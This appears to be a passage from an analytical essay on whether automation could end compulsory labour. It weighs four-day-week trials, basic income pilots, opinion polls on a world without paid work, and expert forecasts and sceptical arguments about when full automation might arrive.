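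In Britain, 61 organisations with about 2,900 employees tried a shorter working week for six months in 2022. Average hours fell from 38 to 34 a week, so many people did not get a whole extra day off. At the end, 71 per cent of employees felt less burnt out, and 56 of the organisations said they would continue. Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues (2025) pooled results from 141 organisations in six countries, including many of the British ones, and compared them with 12 firms that had kept their usual hours. Staff on the shorter week reported less burnout and better health and job satisfaction, and the improvements were largest among those whose hours fell most.

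None of these four-day-week trials was randomised. Firms volunteered, and a manager who volunteers probably already expects the change to work. Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead badly. *Using Household Grants to Benchmark the Cost Effectiveness* (2020) studied a job-training programme and cash grants for young Rwandans. Among people who received neither, employment rose from 33 to 48 per cent in eighteen months. Without that comparison group, the researchers would have credited this rise to the programme or the grants. The 12 comparison firms in Fan and Schor's study reduce this problem but do not remove it, because they were not chosen at random.

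Better evidence comes from an older Swedish trial of shorter days, in which researchers randomly divided 33 workplaces into two groups (Schiller and colleagues, 2017). Staff in one group worked 25 per cent less for eighteen months on full pay. They slept about 23 minutes longer on workdays and felt less stressed than staff in the other group. Shorter hours therefore seem to make employees better off when their pay stays the same.

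Whether output also stays the same depends on the job. An office can save time by cancelling meetings, but an old people's home needs somebody on the ward all night. When a home in Gothenburg cut its 68 nurses' working day from eight hours to six, it had to hire 17 more people. If machines did more of the work, a country could afford such shifts more easily. But it is hard to estimate the cost of a national limit on hours from voluntary trials in firms with time to spare.

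### What small trials miss

Many trials are too small to measure what they set out to measure. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, counts at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025. Across the 30 randomised pilots with published results on employment, employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Only four of the 30 paid 500 people or more. A simple average gives a noisy trial of 50 people as much weight as the larger one in Texas and Illinois, where employment fell by 4.1 points. The larger trial is more reliable, at least for Americans on low incomes.

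The payments in these trials are temporary, and a larger sample would not change that. Three years at $1,000 a month comes to $36,000, while a 25-year-old who expected the same payments until she was 65 would expect $480,000. Someone who resigned on three years' money would soon need another job and would have to explain the gap. The American recipients searched harder for work in the final year. Temporary payments can also exaggerate the response, because someone may use them to take a break she would have taken eventually. On balance, payments for life would probably lead more people to stop working, because they provide more money and greater security.

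Most trials also scatter recipients among neighbours who receive nothing, still go to work and expect the recipients to do the same. In the 1970s, the Canadian province of Manitoba instead offered a guaranteed income to every household in the small town of Dauphin for three years. The sociologists David Calnitsky and Jonathan Latner (2017) estimate that the share of people in work or looking for it fell by about 11 percentage points. They attribute nearly 30 per cent of that fall to the whole town being eligible, an effect that a trial of scattered individuals would have missed. The payments shrank as people earned more, which also discouraged work, so a basic income might have had a smaller effect.

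Wages would change too if everyone received a basic income. 107 Germans working an hour less has no effect on wages, but if 40 million did, some employers would raise pay to keep their staff, which would draw people back to work, and others would buy machines. Automation would push wages down. The American trial measured how many people give up a job at today's wages, and more would presumably do so if the wage halved. If wages fell so low that no job was worth having, the number of people who wanted to leave work would no longer matter.

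Recipients in these trials did not fund their own payments through higher taxes. Suppose a government funded $12,000 a year for each adult with an extra 25 per cent tax on earnings. A warehouse worker earning $48,000 would receive $12,000 and pay $12,000 in extra tax, so she would be no richer, and she would lose another 25 cents of each additional dollar she earned. In a trial, she would have received the $12,000 with no extra tax. The trials therefore test payments funded from outside the economy, whereas most workers in a national scheme like this would fund at least part of their own payments. The trials would be a closer comparison for a basic income funded entirely by machine income, but none has yet been funded by taxing machines.

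The Kenyan trial comes closest to testing a permanent income for all. It pays every adult in a village, so researchers can measure changes in local wages, prices and attitudes to work. The payments are due to run for twelve years, until about 2030, which is long enough for people to plan around. But the money comes from donors abroad, the sum is tiny by rich-country standards, and the villages still have plenty of work that people need to do.

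A better trial for a rich country would start with towns about to lose their main employer. A government could choose some of them at random and pay every adult there a comfortable income for twenty years. Within those towns, it could offer some people, also chosen at random, a job paying the same amount instead, as in the Rohingya camp. Researchers could then see how people live when work is scarce but they are not poor, though not what happens when wages fall across a whole country. The main results would take a decade or more, longer than full automation takes in Korinek and Suh's fastest scenario.

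## What people want and what experts expect

Governments will make many decisions about automation before any twenty-year trial could produce results, so they have to go by what voters want and what experts predict. Most Americans do not want a world without jobs. When the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 of them to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work, 67 per cent thought that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity, as Chan and colleagues note. The Bully Pulpit's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports that young people and non-voters were the most open to such a world, but fewer than 30 per cent of them welcomed the chance to pursue their own interests instead. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes a newer, smaller Blue Rose poll in which 65 per cent rejected a world without work, 20 per cent welcomed it and 15 per cent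 were unsure.

In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Although 81 per cent were satisfied with their job, most would leave it for a guaranteed income equal to their pay. One in five would stay even if that income were 120 per cent of their pay, and this share was about the same among low earners (21 per cent) and high earners (22 per cent). People who valued the work for its own sake typically wanted 80 per cent of their pay before they would leave, compared with 70 per cent for people who worked mainly for the money. After Jacobs adjusted for income, occupation and country, this gap shrank to between two and six points.

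These answers are consistent, because someone who takes the guaranteed income can still go back to work, her friends still have jobs and nurses still staff the hospital. Work is optional for her, whereas Blue Rose asked about something close to full automation. Apparently, many people would like to be free of their own job, but few would like everyone's job to disappear. It is uncertain how many would actually resign, because telling a pollster that they would doesn't commit them to doing it.

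### How the wording changes the answer

Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, asked Americans to choose between two statements. Sixty-four per cent chose the statement that AI undermines people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks, and 36 per cent chose the one that AI helps people find greater purpose by freeing them from most routine tasks. The hopeful view did much better here than in the Blue Rose poll, where it got 20 per cent, but this survey had no "unsure" option and its hopeful statement mentioned only routine tasks. Someone who dreads full automation but would like help with paperwork could honestly have picked either.

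People's choice between guaranteed jobs and guaranteed incomes is just as sensitive to wording. *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (Perrigo 2026, in *Time*) reports that in a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries, 52 per cent preferred a society that guaranteed jobs and 39 per cent one that guaranteed incomes. But the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* explains that the guaranteed jobs came with shorter hours and better conditions. Only 27 per cent of respondents thought their present job was good by their own standards, so many were comparing a basic income with a better job than they had. Two-thirds of the sample were under 35 and all came from an online panel, so the exact split means little.

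In 2017 the Pew Research Center asked Americans about two policies separately. Sixty per cent favoured a guaranteed income if machines became able to do many jobs, and 58 per cent favoured paying people for tasks that machines could do faster and more cheaply, so at least 18 per cent favoured both. A poll that asked people to choose between the policies would not show how many would be content with either or would like both. In a Gallup poll from about the same time, only 48 per cent supported a basic income for workers who lost their jobs to AI.

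People may also choose jobs because they doubt that the money would keep coming. In the 64-country survey, 56 per cent distrusted their government to do what is right. When the Collective Intelligence Project asked what their community should get if AI took many jobs, 57 per cent wanted free public services and 10 per cent wanted cash. But when it asked how a global AI fund should deliver its help, 67 per cent wanted cash sent straight to people. The project suspects that people want public services but don't trust public institutions to run them. The Cambridge researcher Gina Neff told Perrigo something similar, that people have more confidence in getting ahead through work than in an AI economy that promises them a stable income. If that is right, some of the 52 per cent want security, and a guarantee they believed in might win them over.

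Some questions push people towards an answer. Blue Rose asked whether the government should help workers who lose their jobs to AI, or give technology companies incentives to beat foreign rivals even if they profited while eliminating American jobs. Gizmodo reported that nearly 60 per cent chose helping the workers. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) objects that the firm also tested a political advertisement with the baseless claim that AI would eliminate 75 per cent of jobs within five years. That criticism is fair, but it does not account for the link people make between jobs and purpose. *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), from a different team at Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, used its own wording and found that 65 per cent of Americans thought people would lose purpose and dignity if AI made work less meaningful.

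### Which tasks workers would hand over

Polls about the future as a whole don't show how people's views differ between tasks within a job. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers about 844 computer tasks from their own occupations. Workers thought about their job security and how much they enjoyed each task, then rated how much they wanted an AI to do it for them, assuming it could do the task completely. The scale ran from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). Workers were positive, by the paper's definition, about automating 46 per cent of the tasks, but this only required an average rating above 3, which stood for "moderately". Only 7 per cent of tasks averaged 4 or more and 6 per cent averaged 2 or less, so workers as a group felt strongly about few tasks.

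Workers most often wanted a task automated to free up time for more valuable work, a reason they gave in 69 per cent of the favourable answers. This assumes that there will be more valuable work to do. A bookkeeper who wants an AI to chase late invoices presumably expects to remain a bookkeeper, so her answer is not evidence that she wants to stop working. Start-ups also do not always build what workers ask for. Shao and colleagues matched companies backed by Y Combinator, a Californian investor, to the tasks in the study, and 41 per cent of the matches were with tasks that workers were not keen to hand over.

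AI may reach some of the pleasant tasks first. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 workers to rate 171 tasks and used a language model to rate about 10,000 in the same way. They counted a task as exposed to AI if it scored high on an index based on patents. Exposed tasks rated higher for happiness, freedom and creativity, while less exposed ones involved more emotional awareness, in-person contact and relationship building. For example, an art director's first sketch of a layout is exposed, but a counsellor's talk with a struggling student is not.

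These differences are small, since Ranjit and colleagues counted any gap of at least a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. On a typical task, the language model's rating was 1.1 points away from a worker's. Such errors mostly cancel out over thousands of tasks, but not if the model tends to rate too high or too low. When Ranjit and colleagues used only the human ratings, six of the seven differences held up, but the one for creativity did not. The result for happiness and freedom is more reliable than the claim that AI threatens creative work. Exposure also includes tasks that AI only speeds up, and a writer who can finish a first draft faster may enjoy her day more.

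Tiring physical work can be satisfying too. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) describes research in which assembly workers valued some of the physical and social parts of their job and mainly wanted relief from rushing and safety problems. Many Americans expect to depend on manual work if AI does other kinds of work. For *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce*, the polling firm Change Research asked nearly 1,000 voters in April how people should then earn a living and find purpose, and they answered in their own words. One woman asked, "Are we all supposed to be landscapers?" The most common suggestion was work that needs human contact, such as nursing and teaching, but many recommended the skilled trades.

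### Would people still feel this way afterwards?

Nearly everyone who answers these polls lives in a society of workers, so Cholbi's argument about adaptive preferences applies to whatever they say for or against work. There is also direct evidence that attitudes depend on what machines can do. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 Americans about 940 occupations. People accepted automating about 30 per cent of them with the AI of the time, and 58 per cent when they imagined an AI that was better and cheaper than a person, according to the Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*

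That rise came from imagining better machines, and living with them for years might change attitudes more. In the other 42 per cent of occupations, even a better and cheaper machine was not enough. The HBS AI Institute, which summarises the research, recommends keeping people involved in morally sensitive tasks. Some opposition may be firmer still. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a study in which most American opponents of AI said that proof of its safety and benefits would not change their minds. Few people can predict what would change their minds, so their answers are better evidence of how strongly they feel now than of how they will feel in ten years.

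What people want today is a better guide to the speed of the shift, because they will vote while it happens. In September CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow the development of AI but not to stop it. Yet 58 per cent told Blue Rose that they would push a button to stop AI from advancing, according to Teslo. Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of lower-wage workers would stop AI that could eliminate a lot of jobs. Voters polled by The Argument, a magazine, opposed a ban on automation in most of the industries they were asked about, except software engineering and manufacturing.

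On balance, people in these polls favour a slower shift, though they disagree about how much slower. As far as these reports show, no pollster asked what people would give up for a slower shift. Someone who would stop AI to protect her job might hesitate if told that this would delay a cancer drug by five years.

### When experts expect full automation

The best-known survey of AI researchers is three years old and now mainly of historical interest. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the results. The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but an even chance that they could do the same for every occupation only by 2116.

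An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the two forecast dates should be about the same. Slow adoption cannot explain the 69 years between them, because both questions were about what would be feasible. The gap most likely arose because the people asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, and one that they expected to be among the last to be automated. It is easier to imagine machines doing "every task" than doing the hardest job one can think of.

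Neither date is very reliable. In 2022, the same questions had yielded 2060 and 2164, so the forecasts moved by 13 and 48 years in little more than a year.

More recent forecasts cover narrower questions. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked economists what would happen at several speeds of AI progress. Even at the fastest, they expected the share of American adults who work or look for work to fall only from about 62 per cent to about 55 per cent by 2050. That drop represents nearly 20 million people, but it is far from full automation. The economists may doubt that firms would use machines for everything that machines could do. They may also find it hard to accept the fastest scenario as given, since in Korinek and Suh's model wages collapse before machines can do every task.

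Bengio and colleagues give no date. They think that by 2030 AI progress could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or, if AI speeds up AI research, accelerate dramatically. Other forecasts are about jobs rather than AI's abilities. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, though he has since suggested that jobs will change and adapt. The World Economic Forum expected about 90 million jobs to disappear worldwide by 2030 and about 170 million new ones to appear.

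The public mostly believes the gloomier forecast. *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), by the Policy Institute at King's College London, found that 56 per cent of people in Britain thought Amodei's prediction likely, while only 25 per cent thought the Forum's was. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* reports that 71 per cent of people in the United States expect AI to lead to fewer jobs. British employers were more hopeful, with 49 per cent expecting AI to create at least as many jobs as it eliminates. Employers know their own hiring plans better than the public does, but 51 per cent also expected companies to spend their savings from AI on more AI, and only 38 per cent expected companies to spend them on hiring people for new roles.

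### Arguments that it will be slow or will never happen

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks where someone can check the result, such as code that must pass a test, and how well it does on open-ended ones. According to Fortune, Narayanan has compared work to a sandwich whose bun is growing while the meat shrinks. Presumably the meat is carrying out a task, and the bun is deciding what to do beforehand and judging the result afterwards. An architect whose software draws plans in a minute might spend her day with clients and building inspectors instead.

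This is a good reason to expect a slower shift, but full automation remains possible because AI might also learn to decide and judge. Much depends on whether AI systems can learn open-ended work that has no clear measure of success. Mechanize is building its simulated workplaces partly to teach them such work, so its results will be useful evidence whether or not it succeeds.

In *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), the economic historian Aaron Benanav questioned whether automation was speeding up. If machines were replacing workers unusually fast, he argued, output per worker should be growing unusually fast, but in rich countries its growth had been slowing for decades. He blamed the shortage of good jobs on weak economic growth. His test is still the right one, but he applied it to the years before modern AI agents. The French and American programming industries, where employment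 is falling while the value they add rises, may be an early case of automation speeding up by that measure. Benanav also argued that people could end most compulsory labour without full automation by sharing out the necessary work. Like Celentano's similar proposal, this doesn't depend on any forecast about machines.

Fernandez Macias (2026), in a working paper for the European Commission, argues that AI cannot fully replace human labour. He divides labour into an operational part, which means carrying out steps that someone could specify in advance, and an agentic part, which means interpreting situations, exercising judgement and adapting. In his view, machines can take over only the operational part, so employers have to remove the judgement from a job before they can automate it. He cites Taylorism, the early-twentieth-century practice of breaking factory work into simple prescribed motions,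 which he thinks usually came before the machines. He says AI only simulates judgement, because a system with real agency could refuse and resist as human workers can.

The history is persuasive, but the conclusion depends on an unusual test. An employer who wants a contract drafted or a boiler diagnosed needs good judgement, and would usually see a worker's ability to refuse as a drawback. If an AI system's simulated judgement gave equally good results, the employer could do without the worker, whether or not the system had real agency. Fernandez Macias could answer that being able to refuse bad orders makes people's work better, as when a nurse stops a doctor from giving the wrong dose. That would be a real limit, but engineers could test for it by checking whether an AI system objects to a wrong dose.

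He also allows for a future in which a few people exercise all the agency and machines do the rest. For everyone else, that would be hard to tell apart from full automation. So even if he is right that someone must stay in charge, it doesn't follow that most workers would keep their jobs.

### How much is known about the route

Ending compulsory labour through automation requires machines to become capable enough, firms to use them, the proceeds to reach people who no longer earn wages, and governments to maintain that income. Most forecasts concern only the first step. If, for illustration, each step had an 80 per cent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, the chance of all four succeeding would be about 41 per cent.

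| Step | What the data cover | What rests on models or analogies | What nobody has measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Tests of software, office tasks and robots | Dates for full automation | Whether machines can do the hardest open-ended jobs |
| Adoption | Use by people and firms; hiring in exposed jobs | How a fast shift would affect displaced workers | How many people an economy can retrain and place in new jobs each year |
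| Income | Trials of small payments; Alaska's dividend | Wages and tax revenue under full automation | How a country would live mainly on what machines produce |
| Politics | Polls; the experience of Gulf states | Theories about workers' leverage | Whether governments would go on paying people whose labour they did not need |

Capability is the best understood of the four, because anyone can give a system a task and see whether it succeeds. But tests lag behind the systems, and they mostly cover tasks that someone can score. Passing many tests therefore doesn't show how soon AI could do the last few jobs, which determine when the need for human labour ends.

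Researchers have good figures on AI use but poor ones on its consequences. Bengio and colleagues reported in February that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. They put use at more than half the population in some countries, but probably under 10 per cent in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. People can use a chatbot every day without their employer reorganising anything, so these numbers do not show how soon jobs will disappear. They suggest that countries may go through the shift at different times, which would let latecomers learn from others but could also leave their workers competing with other countries' machines.

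The gap between data and models is widest for income. The trials paid people modest sums while others still worked, but the models describe an economy in which hardly anyone does. A country could narrow the gap by taxing income from machines early and using the money to pay a small dividend. That would show whether the tax raises as much as economists expect and whether companies move abroad to avoid it.

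The evidence is weakest on politics. Polls record what people want while they still have jobs and politicians still compete for their votes. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's poll, which may be an early warning, 59 per cent of Americans thought that the wealth AI creates should be widely shared, but only 11 per cent of workers were highly confident that government agencies would help if AI significantly affected their jobs. Nobody can run a trial to test whether a government will keep its promises for fifty years to people who can no longer strike. The nearest substitute is to watch how governments treat the first groups of workers who permanently lose their jobs to AI.
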